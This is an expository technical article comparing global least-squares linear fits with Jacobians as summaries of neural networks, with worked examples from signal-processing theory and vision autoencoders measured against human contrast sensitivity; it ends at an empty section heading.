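# Linear approximations of a trained neural network: one matrix fitted to all inputs or the Jacobian at one point

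## Two ways to summarise a network by one matrix

A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, the input vector x, and returns another list, the output vector f(x). In a network that cleans up photographs, both lists hold pixel values, while a classifier's output holds one score per class. The function is nonlinear, so doubling the input does not in general double the output. A linear approximation replaces the function with multiplication by a single matrix, sometimes with a constant vector added.

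There are two main ways to get that matrix. The first is to run the network on many inputs and use least squares to find the matrix that best reproduces its outputs. The second is to compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives, at a single input. Engineers who model machines and circuits have long distinguished the two. MathWorks' software documentation, *Linear Approximation of Nonlinear Black-Box Models*, describes a separate command for each. It warns that the fitted model may hold only for the input signal used to fit it, and that the derivative-based model is accurate only near its operating point.

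Such a matrix can predict outputs without running the network. It can also predict how the output will change when the input changes slightly, which is useful for studying sensitivity and for editing. People also examine the matrix itself to see which patterns the network passes and which it suppresses. When inputs and outputs have the same size, the eigenvectors of the matrix are the patterns that come out unchanged except for a scaling factor. For a matrix of any shape, the singular value decomposition pairs each of a set of input patterns with an output pattern and a gain, the size of the output divided by the size of the input. Galan, Martinez-Garcia and colleagues (2016) point out in *Derivatives and Inverse of a Linear-Nonlinear Multi-Layer Spatial Vision Model* that a layered system loses information along directions with very small singular values.

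The real network can depend on patterns found in this way. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, fitted a matrix and a constant to a small network that classifies handwritten digits, then removed the input patterns with the largest singular values from every test image. The network's accuracy fell below 50% when four patterns were removed and to near chance when all ten were, although a person could still read the digits.

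### The global linear fit

Suppose inputs come from some stated distribution, such as patches of natural photographs. The global linear fit is the matrix W and constant b that minimise the average squared error |f(x) − (Wx + b)|² over that distribution. The solution is ordinary linear regression, with the network's outputs as the thing to predict:

W = Cov(f(x), x) Cov(x)⁻¹  and  b = E[f(x)] − W E[x]

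Here E is the average over the distribution, Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Cov(f(x), x) contains the covariance of each output with each input. The inverse exists as long as the inputs vary in every direction. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that the formula requires neither derivatives nor Gaussian inputs, and describes the result as "a statistical compromise slope". Changing the input distribution or replacing squared error with another measure of error can change W.

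The best linear fit to a curve such as x² depends on the distribution of inputs. A textbook, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), works out the best line for inputs spread evenly over three ranges. From −1 to 1, the line is flat at height 1/3. From 0 to 1 it is x − 1/6, and from −1 to 0 it is −x − 1/6. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) states the general rule that the best linear coefficients depend on the input distribution if and only if the function is nonlinear. The shape of the distribution matters as well as its range. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) fits a line to the arctangent, an S-shaped curve, using Gaussian, uniform and sine-wave inputs with the same peak value, and gets three different slopes. The slopes differ because the Gaussian inputs cluster near zero, while the sine wave spends most of its time near its extremes.

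With a finite sample, a common shortcut is to stack the N inputs as columns of a matrix X and the N outputs as columns of Y, then compute W = Y X†, where X† is the pseudoinverse, the least-squares substitute for an inverse. Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2021) write the global fit of an image network this way in *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*. The shortcut omits the intercept b, so it estimates E[f(x) xᵀ] E[x xᵀ]⁻¹, which has raw products where the full formula has covariances. The two matrices differ by b E[x]ᵀ E[x xᵀ]⁻¹.

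If the inputs average to zero, the shortcut gives the right W, but its predictions omit any nonzero mean in the outputs. If the inputs do not average to zero, W comes out different unless b is zero, because the slope has to change to fit the data with a line through the origin. For x² on inputs from 0 to 1, the formula in *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) gives a slope through the origin of E[x³]/E[x²] = 3/4, whereas the line with an intercept has slope 1. Subtracting both means before fitting, or appending a constant 1 to every input, fixes the problem.

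The usual score for a linear summary is the explained variance, R², which is one minus the ratio of the prediction's average squared error to the variance of the network's output. A perfect summary scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean output scores 0. The global fit with an intercept cannot score below 0 on the distribution it was fitted to, because always predicting the mean is one of the possible fits. Other summaries can score below 0. For x² on inputs from −1 to 1, for example, the fit through the origin has slope zero, so it predicts zero everywhere and its R² is −1.25.

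### The Jacobian at one input

The Jacobian J(x₀) is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j, taken at the input x₀, the expansion point. It enters through the first-order Taylor expansion:

f(x₀ + δ) ≈ f(x₀) + J(x₀) δ

The right-hand side is the local linear approximation. Its error shrinks faster than the change δ, so it becomes exact in the limit of small changes. Each row of J shows how one output responds to every input, and Galan and colleagues call these rows local receptive fields. "Local" here means close to x₀ in the space of all images, not confined to a small patch of the picture, so a tiny change spread over every pixel is local.

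Computing J needs no data beyond x₀. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) describes the method for a standard layered network. The method runs the network once at x₀ and records the input to each unit's nonlinearity. A layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W_ℓ and then applies a nonlinearity has the Jacobian D_ℓ W_ℓ, where D_ℓ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of each unit's nonlinearity at its recorded input. Multiplying the layer Jacobians in order gives J. Global fits to each layer generally can't be combined this way. Schoukens, Pintelon and colleagues (2015), in *Structure Discrimination in Block-Oriented Models Using Linear Approximations*, stress that the best linear approximation of a chain of nonlinear systems generally differs from the product of the best approximations of its parts.

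For images, zero is a natural expansion point, provided that pixel values measure the departure from mean grey. The zero vector is then a flat grey field. Contrast is how far an image departs from that field, and Li and colleagues measure it by the standard deviation of the pixel values. Every faint image, whatever it depicts, is a small step away from zero, so the one matrix J(0) covers all of them. (With raw pixel values running from 0 to 1 the zero vector is black, and the argument collapses.)

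The approximation around grey is f(0) + J(0)x. Li and colleagues drop f(0) by assuming that the response to the grey field is zero. That assumption can fail in a network with bias terms, the constants that its layers add. If f(0) is not zero, J(0)x approximates only the change from f(0). It is also easy to define one matrix and compute the other. *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines its matrix as the Jacobian at zero but computes it by regression, using a pseudoinverse over 130,000 image patches, which gives a global fit without an intercept. Li and colleagues, whose paper builds on that work, say that regression was the more straightforward method, and they list the two matrices separately.

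The Jacobian requires a derivative at x₀, but no input distribution or error criterion. It is a good approximation only for changes small enough that curvature doesn't matter. The usable radius depends on the network, and Yan and colleagues observe that it shrinks where the function bends sharply. Schoukens and colleagues prove that, for a function of one variable, the best linear fit tends to the derivative at a fixed point as the spread of Gaussian inputs around that point shrinks to zero. At a kink, where no derivative exists, the fit tends to the mean of the slopes on the left and the right.

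### The averaged Jacobian and the optimal linear solution

The averaged Jacobian, E[J(x)], is the mean of the Jacobians at many inputs drawn from a distribution. It equals the global fit when the inputs are Gaussian, but in general the two differ. For one input variable, *Assumption Lean Regression* describes the least-squares slope as an average of the slopes of straight lines between random pairs of points on the curve, with each pair weighted by the squared distance between its inputs. The averaged Jacobian instead averages the slopes of tangents at single points, so a wiggle that hardly changes the outputs can still affect it.

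The optimal linear solution is the matrix that best solves the training task. It is fitted to the correct answers, such as the clean photographs that belong to a set of noisy ones, rather than to the network's outputs. Li and colleagues use it as a baseline. The global fit would equal this matrix if the network had learned its task perfectly in the squared-error sense. Such a network would output the average correct answer at each input, and Buja and colleagues show that the best linear approximation to a noisy quantity is also the best linear approximation to its average at each input. Where the two matrices differ, the network is making errors that a linear function of the input could partly correct.

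### All four matrices for a two-pixel image

Li and colleagues illustrate the alternatives with two-pixel images, which fit on a flat diagram. A simpler two-pixel example allows exact numbers. Any two-pixel image, with values measured relative to grey, can be written as (m + d, m − d), where m is the shared brightness and d is half the difference between the pixels. In this example, every clean image contains an edge, with d equal to ½ or −½ equally often. Noise adds to d a value distributed uniformly between −½ and ½, so the noisy d is uniform between −1 and 1. The shared brightness has no noise, averages zero and varies independently of d.

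A toy network returns m unchanged and replaces d with g(d) = 1.5d − d³. It removes noise passably well, with a mean squared error in d of 0.043, compared with 0.0625 for the best linear method.

All four matrices pass the shared brightness with gain 1 and multiply the difference pattern by some gain k. In terms of pixels, each has (1 + k)/2 on the diagonal and (1 − k)/2 off it, so k is all that separates them:

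- For the Jacobian at grey, k is the slope of g at zero, which is 1.5.
- For the global linear fit, k = E[d g(d)]/E[d²] = (1.5/3 − 1/5)/(1/3) = 0.9.
- For the averaged Jacobian, k is the mean of 1.5 − 3d², which is 0.5.
- For the optimal linear solution, k is the variance of the clean d over that of the noisy d, (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75.

| Matrix | Gain k | Prediction at d = 0.1 (network: 0.149) | Prediction at d = 0.8 (network: 0.688) | R² for the difference signal |
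|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian at grey | 1.5 | 0.150 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| Global linear fit | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Averaged Jacobian | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Optimal linear solution | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The Jacobian's output is almost perfect for the faint edge but far too large for the strong one. The global fit is off by 40% on the faint edge but has the best overall score, because it is fitted to all inputs. The two matrices also give opposite descriptions of what the network does. The Jacobian has −0.25 off the diagonal, so each output pixel subtracts some of its neighbour, which is sharpening. The global fit has +0.05 there, which is a very slight blur. Both descriptions are correct, because the network exaggerates faint differences between the pixels but shrinks differences a little when taken over its whole range of inputs.

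The averaged Jacobian is lowest because g slopes downward near the ends of the range, with a slope of −1.5 at d = 1, and those slopes count as much as the ones in the middle. *Optimally weighted average derivative effects* (2023) shows that least-squares coefficients are weighted averages of derivatives, so the global fit also averages slopes. In this example, its weight at d is proportional to 1 − d², which falls to zero at the ends.

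A linear summary of a network is therefore best judged by which behaviour of the network the matrix predicts, on which inputs, and with what error. It makes little sense to ask which matrix is the right linear version of the network. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) similarly shows that eight popular methods for explaining a model's predictions all approximate the model with a simpler function, and differ only in the neighbourhood of inputs and the measure of error they use. It also shows that none of them can be best on every neighbourhood.

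## One nonlinear unit, worked with numbers

Most of the disagreement between the Jacobian and the global fit appears even in a single unit with one input and one output. Each matrix is then a single number. The Jacobian is the unit's slope at one point, and the global fit is the slope of the line fitted to all inputs.

### A unit that saturates

This example uses the unit f(x) = erf(x/√2), where erf is the error function. Its graph is an S-shaped curve through the origin, nearly straight for small x and almost flat, close to 1 or −1, when x is far from zero. We assume the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, which would correspond to contrast in an image network.

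The derivative is f′(x) = √(2/π) e^(−x²/2), so the local slope at zero is √(2/π), or 0.798, whatever the inputs are. The global slope depends on s. For Gaussian inputs it equals the average of the derivative over the inputs (the proof comes below), so one integral gives it:

E[f′(x)] = √(2/π) ∫ e^(−x²/2) · e^(−x²/(2s²)) / (s√(2π)) dx = √(2/π) / √(1 + s²)

The product of the two exponentials is a bell curve narrower than the input distribution by a factor of √(1 + s²). Its area is smaller by the same factor, which gives the result.

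We also need the variance of the output to compute R². The unit's output at x is the average sign of x + z, where z is standard Gaussian noise, so the variance is the average product of two such signs with the same x but independent noise. This average is (2/π) arcsin(s²/(1 + s²)), by a formula that Bussgang (1952) quotes from J. H. Van Vleck's work on clipped noise in *Crosscorrelation Functions of Amplitude-Distorted Gaussian Signals*.

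| Input standard deviation s | Local slope at 0 | Global slope | R² of the global line | R² of the line with the local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.798 | 0.794 | near 1 | near 1 |
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.564 | 0.955 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.798 | 0.252 | 0.804 | −2.95 |

At s = 0.1 nearly every input falls on the straight part of the curve, and the two lines are almost the same. At s = 3 about three quarters of the inputs are larger than 1 in magnitude, where the curve bends and then flattens. For an input of 3 the unit returns 0.997, while the local line predicts 2.39 and the global line predicts 0.76. For an input of 0.3 the unit returns 0.236. The local line predicts 0.239, and the global line predicts 0.076, which is too small by a factor of three. The global line fits small inputs poorly because large inputs dominate the squared error.

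A simple formula connects the last two columns. If k is the global slope, a line through the origin with any other slope c has a mean squared error that is larger by (c − k)²s². For a unit whose average output is zero, it follows that

R² of the line with slope c = (R² of the global line) × [1 − (c/k − 1)²]

The score turns negative once c is more than twice k, which for this unit happens at s = √3 ≈ 1.73. Beyond that point, predicting zero for every input is more accurate than using the local line. As s grows, the unit saturates and behaves more like a switch between −1 and 1. The R² of the global line falls only toward 2/π ≈ 0.64, while that of the local line falls without limit. Saturation is the basic reason the two summaries disagree at high contrast, and it has the same effect in vision networks.

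The global slope can also be larger than the local one. If the inputs have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the natural expansion point is 2, where the curve is quite flat and the derivative is 0.108. The global slope is 0.208, because many of the inputs fall on the steeper part of the curve. *Using the Best Linear Approximation With Varying Excitation Signals* (Fakhrizadeh Esfahani, Schoukens and Vanbeylen, 2016) extends Bussgang's result to inputs with a nonzero mean and shows that the best gain of a unit then depends on both the mean and the variance.

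### Units with no slope at zero

The opposite case is a unit with a dead zone. It returns zero when x is between −1 and 1 and rises with slope 1 outside that range, so an input of 1.5 gives 0.5 and an input of −3 gives −2. Its derivative is 0 inside the dead zone and 1 outside it, so the local slope at zero is 0, and for Gaussian inputs the global slope is the probability that an input falls outside the dead zone. That probability is 0.317 at s = 1 and 0.739 at s = 3. Bussgang analyzes the same unit under the name "symmetrical center clipper" and gets the same expression.

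Here the local line predicts zero, which is also the mean output, for every input, so its R² is 0 at every s. The global line fits better as the inputs grow, with an R² of 0.67 at s = 1 and 0.96 at s = 3, because the dead zone is small relative to large inputs. Both lines correctly predict almost zero output for very small inputs, but someone who looked only at the Jacobian at zero would conclude that the unit does nothing, which is badly wrong for large inputs.

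Bussgang also treats the rectifier, which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise (the ReLU unit in neural networks). Larger inputs do not change its global slope, which is ½ at every s because half of the inputs fall on each side of zero. The rectifier has no derivative at zero.

Both slopes can also be zero for a unit that responds strongly. The local slope of f(x) = x² at zero is 0. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, the global slope, E[x³]/s², is also 0 because positive and negative inputs cancel. The global line with an intercept predicts the constant s² and has an R² of 0, while the local line predicts 0 everywhere and has an R² of −0.5. Neither line shows how the output varies, although the input determines the output completely. *Identification of Block-Oriented Nonlinear Systems starting from Linear Approximations* (Schoukens and Tiels, 2016) states the general rule that the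 best linear approximation of any even function is zero for such inputs.

If the inputs have a nonzero mean μ, the slope is no longer zero. The derivative at μ and the global slope both equal 2μ, and the R² of the global line is 2μ²/(2μ² + s²), which is two thirds when the mean equals the standard deviation s. A zero matrix is weak evidence that a network ignores its input, because the network may be responding to the size of a pattern regardless of its sign.

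### Why the global slope is an average derivative

The calculations above relied on the fact that, for Gaussian inputs, the global slope equals the average derivative. The proof takes one integration by parts. A Gaussian density p(x) with mean μ and variance s² has the derivative

p′(x) = −((x − μ)/s²) p(x)

Start from the regression formula for the slope, replace the factor (x − μ)p(x)/s² by −p′(x), and integrate by parts:

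Cov(f(x), x)/s² = ∫ f(x) ((x − μ)/s²) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = E[f′(x)]

The boundary term f(x)p(x) vanishes at both ends because the Gaussian density falls off faster than any reasonable unit grows. *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems* (Demir and Björnson, 2020) gives this argument for inputs with mean zero. Statisticians call the result Stein's lemma. In *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution* (1981), Charles Stein used it as the key step in deriving an unbiased estimate of the error of any procedure that estimates the means of several Gaussian variables at once.

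The same proof works for vectors. The gradient of a Gaussian density with covariance matrix Σ is −Σ⁻¹(x − μ)p(x), and integrating by parts in each input in turn gives

W = Cov(f(x), x) Cov(x)⁻¹ = E[J(x)]

The global fit therefore equals the Jacobian averaged over the input distribution when the inputs are Gaussian, however nonlinear the network is. The Jacobian at a single point equals the global fit only if it matches that average. For the saturating unit at s = 3, the derivative at zero is the largest on the curve and far from typical.

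The lemma applies to functions with kinks but not to those with jumps. For example, a unit that returns the sign of x, which engineers call a one-bit quantiser, has zero derivative everywhere except at the jump. Averaging the derivative over sampled inputs therefore gives 0, although the global slope is √(2/π)/s. Demir and Björnson get this slope by treating the derivative at the jump as an infinitely tall spike with area 2. Networks that round their inputs or internal values have such jumps, so their averaged Jacobian can fail to reflect a strong overall trend.

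Bussgang came to the same subject from signal processing. Engineers often compare two noisy signals by their cross-correlation, which is the average product of one signal with a delayed copy of the other, plotted against the delay. Bussgang proved that if both signals are Gaussian and one passes through a memoryless distortion, the distortion only multiplies the cross-correlation curve by a constant, even if an amplifier clips the signal severely. Bussgang suggested a simpler correlator based on this result, which deliberately clips one signal so that it can switch the other on and off instead of multiplying continuously.

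That constant is the global slope. In the formula now called the Bussgang decomposition, the output equals a gain times the input plus uncorrelated distortion. Demir and Björnson point out that this formula follows from the theorem but doesn't appear in the 1952 report.

Demir and Björnson show that the theorem implies a diagonal fitted matrix when each unit in a layer acts only on its own input and the inputs are jointly Gaussian, even if those inputs are strongly correlated. The matrix has one gain per unit and no spurious links between units.

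### Inputs that are not Gaussian

With other distributions the global slope and the average derivative generally part. Take f(x) = x³ with x uniform between −a and a. The local slope at zero is 0. The averages E[x²] = a²/3 and E[x⁴] = a⁴/5 give

- global slope: E[x · x³]/E[x²] = (a⁴/5)/(a²/3) = 3a²/5
- average derivative: E[3x²] = a²

The average derivative is two thirds larger than the global slope because it gives full weight to the steep ends of the curve. This makes it a worse predictor, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.84 for the global line.

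*Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon, 2016) gives a general formula for the global slope of a polynomial, which depends on the higher moments of the input. For a cubic and inputs with mean zero, the formula reduces to E[x⁴]/E[x²]. The table below applies it to four distributions with the same variance s².

| Input distribution | Local slope at 0 | Average derivative | Global slope |
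|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | 0 | 3s² | 1.5s² |
| Uniform | 0 | 3s² | 1.8s² |
| Gaussian | 0 | 3s² | 3s² |
| Two-sided exponential | 0 | 3s² | 6s² |

The average derivative depends only on the variance, so it is the same in every row. The global slope varies by a factor of four because it depends on a fourth power, which rare large inputs strongly affect. The two-sided exponential has heavier tails than the Gaussian, which pushes the global slope above the average derivative. Predicting the sign of the gap between the two therefore requires knowing something about the tails. Language models have such a gap too, since their internal vectors are not Gaussian.

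The Gaussian row reflects a special property of the normal distribution. Brown, DasGupta and colleagues study an identity essentially equivalent to Stein's and show that, within some families of distributions, only the normal distribution satisfies it. For other distributions, the average derivative can't be relied on to give the fitted slope. *Bussgang revisited* (2024) notes that engineers can still use the decomposition if they compute the gain from the actual input distribution.

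With several inputs, a non-Gaussian distribution can also create links that do not exist in the network. Let u and v be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let a layer of two cubic units receive x₁ = u and x₂ = u + v/2. Each output is the cube of its own input, so every Jacobian is diagonal. The averaged Jacobian has 1 and 1.25 on its diagonal. The global fit, however, is

- output 1 ≈ 0.60x₁
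- output 2 ≈ 1.15x₂ − 0.30x₁

The linear fit gives x₁ a substantial negative weight, even though output 2 does not depend on x₁ once x₂ is fixed. This is because x₁ carries information about how u and v combined to produce x₂, which helps predict the cube. The weight is correct for prediction, but it does not represent a connection in the network, and changing x₁ alone would not alter output 2.

Schoukens and colleagues report the same effect with signals that vary over time. They passed noise through a cubic unit with no memory. When the noise was Gaussian, the fitted linear model had the same gain at every frequency, as Bussgang's theorem requires. When they used uniform noise and first mixed each value with half of the previous one, the gain varied with frequency, as if the unit had a memory. The gain also depended on which of two mixing filters they used.

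Some non-Gaussian inputs also avoid these false links. Schoukens and Tiels review a wider class of inputs, called separable, for which Bussgang's proportionality still holds. It includes all elliptically symmetric distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses like those of a Gaussian. For separable inputs, the fitted matrix of a layer of separate units stays diagonal, but its entries need not equal the average derivatives. For a sine wave, which is separable, the gain in the table above is 1.5s², while the average derivative is 3s².

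### From small-signal models to the best linear approximation

The textbook chapter *Describing Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Random Inputs* traces how engineers came to use both kinds of line. The oldest method, small-signal linearisation, uses a line to approximate a component's behaviour near its operating point.

For larger signals, engineers let the gain depend on the input. For a sine-wave input, the gain is the ratio of the output's component at the input frequency to the input. They called this gain, as a function of the input's amplitude, a describing function. For random inputs, R. C. Booton proposed in the 1950s choosing the gain that minimises the mean squared error. This method became known as statistical linearisation, and its gain is the global slope.

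Other engineers proposed different criteria, such as choosing the gain so that the linear model's output has the same mean square as the real output. For the saturating unit at s = 3, this gives a gain of 0.281, compared with 0.252 from least squares. The larger gain predicts individual values less well. The chapter describes H. W. Smith's tests of several of these methods on feedback systems. All of them did very well when the input to the nonlinear part was close to Gaussian. When one failed, they all did, mainly because the input was no longer close to Gaussian. Booton's method was slightly better in those cases, and it also needed less computation.

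The chapter also covers inputs that are the sum of several signals, and assigns each signal its own gain. For the cubic unit with a sine wave of amplitude A plus Gaussian noise of variance s², the sine wave's gain is 3A²/4 + 3s². Without noise, a very faint sine wave has almost no gain, which matches the zero slope at the origin. With noise, its gain is about 3s², the average derivative, because the noise keeps moving the input to steeper parts of the curve. In the saturating unit, noise instead lowers the gain for a faint added signal, from 0.798 without noise to 0.252 at s = 3.

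The averaged Jacobian therefore predicts the average effect of adding a small change to typical inputs, whatever their distribution, while the Jacobian at zero predicts the effect of adding the same change to an all-zero input.

More recent work calls the least-squares model the best linear approximation. Schoukens and colleagues compare it with the Taylor approach on the arctangent curve, and extend both from straight lines to polynomials of up to order 11. The Taylor polynomials become excellent near zero, but outside the range from −1 to 1 they do not converge, however many higher derivatives at zero they include. The least-squares polynomials improve more slowly, but they improve over the whole fitted range, from −3 to 3.

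The same researchers measured how a linear model becomes less accurate as signals grow. They tested an electronic circuit that imitates a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. They drove it with a sum of many sine waves and left some frequencies out. A linear system responds only at frequencies in its input, so any regular output at the missing ones had to come from nonlinearity. At the lowest drive level, the distortion was 30 decibels below the linear part of the output, or about a thirtieth of its amplitude. At the highest level, it was as large as the linear part.

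The fitted model also changed. As the drive increased, the oscillator's resonance, the frequency at which it responds most strongly, moved up. On an F-16 wing, where a bolted joint holds a missile, the resonance near 7 hertz moved down. A larger amplitude can therefore change which patterns a system responds to most strongly, as well as how strongly it responds overall. The same can happen in a network with many units, because the units do not all saturate at the same input size.

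In a separate test, Schoukens and colleagues fitted a linear model to the oscillator's response to random noise of constant strength, then applied the model to noise that slowly grew stronger. The predictions were good for weak inputs but failed completely once the noise exceeded the level used for fitting. *Nonlinear System Identification* therefore advises engineers to choose a test signal whose frequency content and amplitude distribution match the intended use.

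For very weak test signals, the fitted slope matches the derivative. To judge whether a signal is weak enough, Schoukens and Tiels suggest checking that the nonlinear distortion is lower than the measurement noise. A trained network usually has no measurement noise, so the user has to choose a tolerance. For the saturating unit, the fitted slope stays within 1% of the derivative up to s = 0.14, and within 10% up to s = 0.48.

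### The part that the line leaves out

Subtracting the global line leaves the residual, which is r = f(x) − kx for a unit whose average output is zero. The residual is uncorrelated with the input because k is the least-squares slope. If any correlation were left, a different slope would fit better. The residual is determined by x, so it isn't random noise that the network adds. Schoukens and colleagues call it "nonlinear noise", but concede that the name may mislead.

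The input determines the residual exactly, so the two are not independent even though they are uncorrelated. For the saturating unit at s = 3, the residual is always 0.24 when the input is 3 and −1.27 when the input is 9. Zero correlation means only that a straight line can't predict any of the residual from the input, and a curve could still predict it perfectly. With f(x) = x², the residual contains all of the output's variation.

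A regression program normally estimates the uncertainty of a slope by assuming that the residual is independent of the input, which is false for a nonlinear unit. Schoukens and colleagues calculate the effect for the unit f(x) = xⁿ with Gaussian inputs. Over repeated fits on fresh samples, the variance of the slope is 2n + 1 times what the program reports. For a cubic unit the factor is 7, so the reported error bars are too narrow by a factor of about 2.6. This happens because large inputs have both the most influence on the slope and the largest residuals. Error bars can also be too narrow when a matrix is fitted to a finite sample of a network's outputs, and refitting on fresh samples is a safer way to judge the uncertainty.

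Communications engineers make a similar simplification when they estimate how much data a distorted radio link can carry. Demir and Björnson explain that treating the distortion as independent Gaussian noise gives a rate the link can certainly achieve. A receiver that uses the information in the distortion can achieve a higher rate. They also show that the residuals of separate units are generally correlated when the inputs are correlated, even where the fitted matrix is diagonal. Two identical units with nearly identical inputs have nearly identical residuals, so averaging their outputs does not remove the error of the linear approximation.

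## Vision autoencoders probed at low and high contrast

A single saturating unit has one slope for small inputs and a lower one over its whole range. One can test whether a trained vision network behaves the same way by showing it the same striped pattern at several contrasts and measuring its gain at each. Li and colleagues did this with networks that clean up photographs. They also compared the networks' gains with a standard measurement of human eyesight, and this comparison complicates the choice between the Jacobian and the global fit.

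### Contrast sensitivity as a gain

The human measurement uses gratings, which are stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. The experimenter lowers the contrast until a person can only just see the stripes. *The Contrast Sensitivity Function* (Hou, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines sensitivity as one divided by that threshold contrast, so a threshold of 0.5% gives a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function plots sensitivity against spatial frequency, the number of stripes per degree of visual angle.

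For black-and-white patterns, the curve peaks at middle frequencies, which Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) put between 2 and 4 cycles per degree in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human…*. They attribute the decline at high frequencies to the optics of the eye. The decline at low frequencies comes from lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells suppress one another and so respond less to gradual changes in lighting.

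In a simple model, a person sees a grating when the visual system's response reaches a fixed size θ. A faint grating with frequency f and contrast c produces a response g(f)c, where g(f) is the gain. The threshold contrast is then θ/g(f), and the sensitivity is g(f)/θ. The human curve is therefore proportional to the gain at very low contrast if θ is the same at every frequency. The matching quantity in a network is the Jacobian at grey.

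The eigenvalues of that Jacobian give the whole curve at once if the network treats all positions alike. Let T be the matrix that shifts an image by one pixel. Treating positions alike means that f(Tx) = T f(x), apart from effects at the edges. Differentiating both sides gives J(Tx)T = T J(x). A flat grey field looks the same after a shift, so at x = 0 this becomes

J(0) T = T J(0)

A sine wave can be written as a complex exponential e. Shifting it only multiplies it by a number μ, so T e = μ e. Then T(J(0)e) = J(0)(T e) = μ J(0)e, so shifting the output J(0)e also multiplies it by μ. Only multiples of e have this property for shifts in every direction, so J(0)e = λe for some number λ. This makes e an eigenvector of J(0), and the size of λ is the gain at that frequency.

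The two-pixel images used earlier have only two frequencies, the shared brightness and the difference pattern, and their gains, 1 and k, make up the whole sensitivity curve. Colour images have three values per pixel, so each frequency has a 3 × 3 block of gains instead of one number.

The argument that the Jacobian has sine waves as eigenvectors fails at a photograph, because a shifted photograph is a different input with a different Jacobian. The single matrix fitted to all inputs has sine waves as eigenvectors only if shifts also leave the distribution of input images unchanged.

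### The task and the three matrices

Around 1990 Joseph Atick and colleagues suggested that human contrast sensitivity comes from the need to clean up the image on the retina. Li and colleagues tested the idea with autoencoders, networks that take in an image and return one of the same size. They blurred photographs as the eye's optics would, added retina-like noise, and trained the networks on 18,000 images to return the clean originals. The networks had two to eight layers, with either sigmoid or ReLU units. Each layer was convolutional, applying the same small filters at every position, so the networks treated positions roughly alike.

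Stack the degraded images as the columns of X, the clean ones as the columns of C, and the network's outputs as the columns of Y. The three matrices that Li and colleagues define are then

- the optimal linear solution, C X†
- the global linear fit, Y X†
- the Jacobian at grey, J(0)

Every matrix Li and colleagues display is a global fit. They never compute the Jacobian, even at grey, and their evidence about low contrast comes from gratings.

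### Gratings in place of the Jacobian

The gratings had contrasts from 0.07 to 0.6. In the two-layer networks, the gain fell as contrast rose, as it does in the saturating unit. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, a paper on modelling vision from image databases, describes a similar pattern in human vision, where the response climbs steeply at low contrast and then levels off. In the deeper networks, responses instead grew either in proportion to contrast or faster.

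The global fit can underestimate or overestimate a network's gain for faint patterns. If photographs mostly drive a two-layer network into its saturated range, the fit will underestimate the gain for a faint grating. In a deeper network with an expanding response, the fit will overestimate that gain. An expanding response makes sense for a network trained to remove noise, since a very faint pattern is more likely to be noise than a strong one, but the grating results alone don't establish that this is the reason.

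The faintest grating, with a contrast of 0.07, would be an excellent substitute for the Jacobian if the network's response were smooth and treated light and dark symmetrically. The gain would then depart from its zero-contrast value roughly as the square of the contrast, so the departure at 0.07 would be about (0.07/0.6)², or 1.4%, of the departure at 0.6. But if the network has something like a dead zone below 0.07, measurements with this grating would not reveal it. People can see gratings many times fainter than 0.07, so the human curve covers contrasts lower than any tested on the network.

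Li and colleagues could not use much lower contrasts because of the noise that the networks failed to remove. Suppose a network has a true gain of 0.8 and leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in its output. Dividing the standard deviation of the output by that of the input grating gives an apparent gain of √(0.8² + (0.02/c)²), where c is the contrast. At a contrast of 0.07 the apparent gain is 0.85, which is tolerable. At 0.01 it is 2.15, almost all of it due to noise.

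Averaging the output over many noise samples would remove this error, but for a faint grating it would give the Jacobian averaged over noisy grey fields. This can differ a good deal from the Jacobian at grey, just as noise lowers the saturating unit's gain for a faint added signal.

The Jacobian at grey can be computed without noise. Automatic differentiation gives it exactly, or one can subtract the network's output for plain grey from its output for an extremely faint noiseless grating and divide by the contrast, though ReLU networks can have a kink at that point. This Jacobian would describe the network at an input quite unlike its training images, which were all noisy. Human eyes are never free of noise either, so the noise-averaged Jacobian is arguably the better counterpart of the human curve.

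### The fitted matrix looks more human than the network

Li and colleagues also replaced each network with its global fit and again measured how well it restored images and how far its sensitivity curve was from the human one. The table gives the results for a six-layer ReLU network. Lower is better in both columns.

| System | Reconstruction error | Distance from the human curve |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer ReLU network | 8.5 | 33.1 |
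| Its global linear fit | 12.5 | 23.1 |
| Optimal linear solution | 13.1 | 24.4 |

Linearising the network raised its error by almost half and made its curve 30% closer to the human one. The optimal linear solution, which is derived without a network, has nearly the same error and nearly the same distance from the human curve (last row of the table). This suggests that the closer match comes from doing the task in the best linear way, and not from a human-like filter inside the network that the matrix revealed.

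The matrix may well model human early vision better than the network does, but it describes the network poorly because it loses all of the network's advantage over linear methods. The matrix's response to a grating is not a reliable prediction of the network's response.

Li and colleagues report that deeper networks did the task better but that their sensitivity curves were less like the human one. The same comparison may help to explain this. If the best linear solution already has a fairly human curve, a network that improves on it by being nonlinear can move away from the human curve, and its training does not penalize the difference.

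### Why different networks have nearly the same global fit

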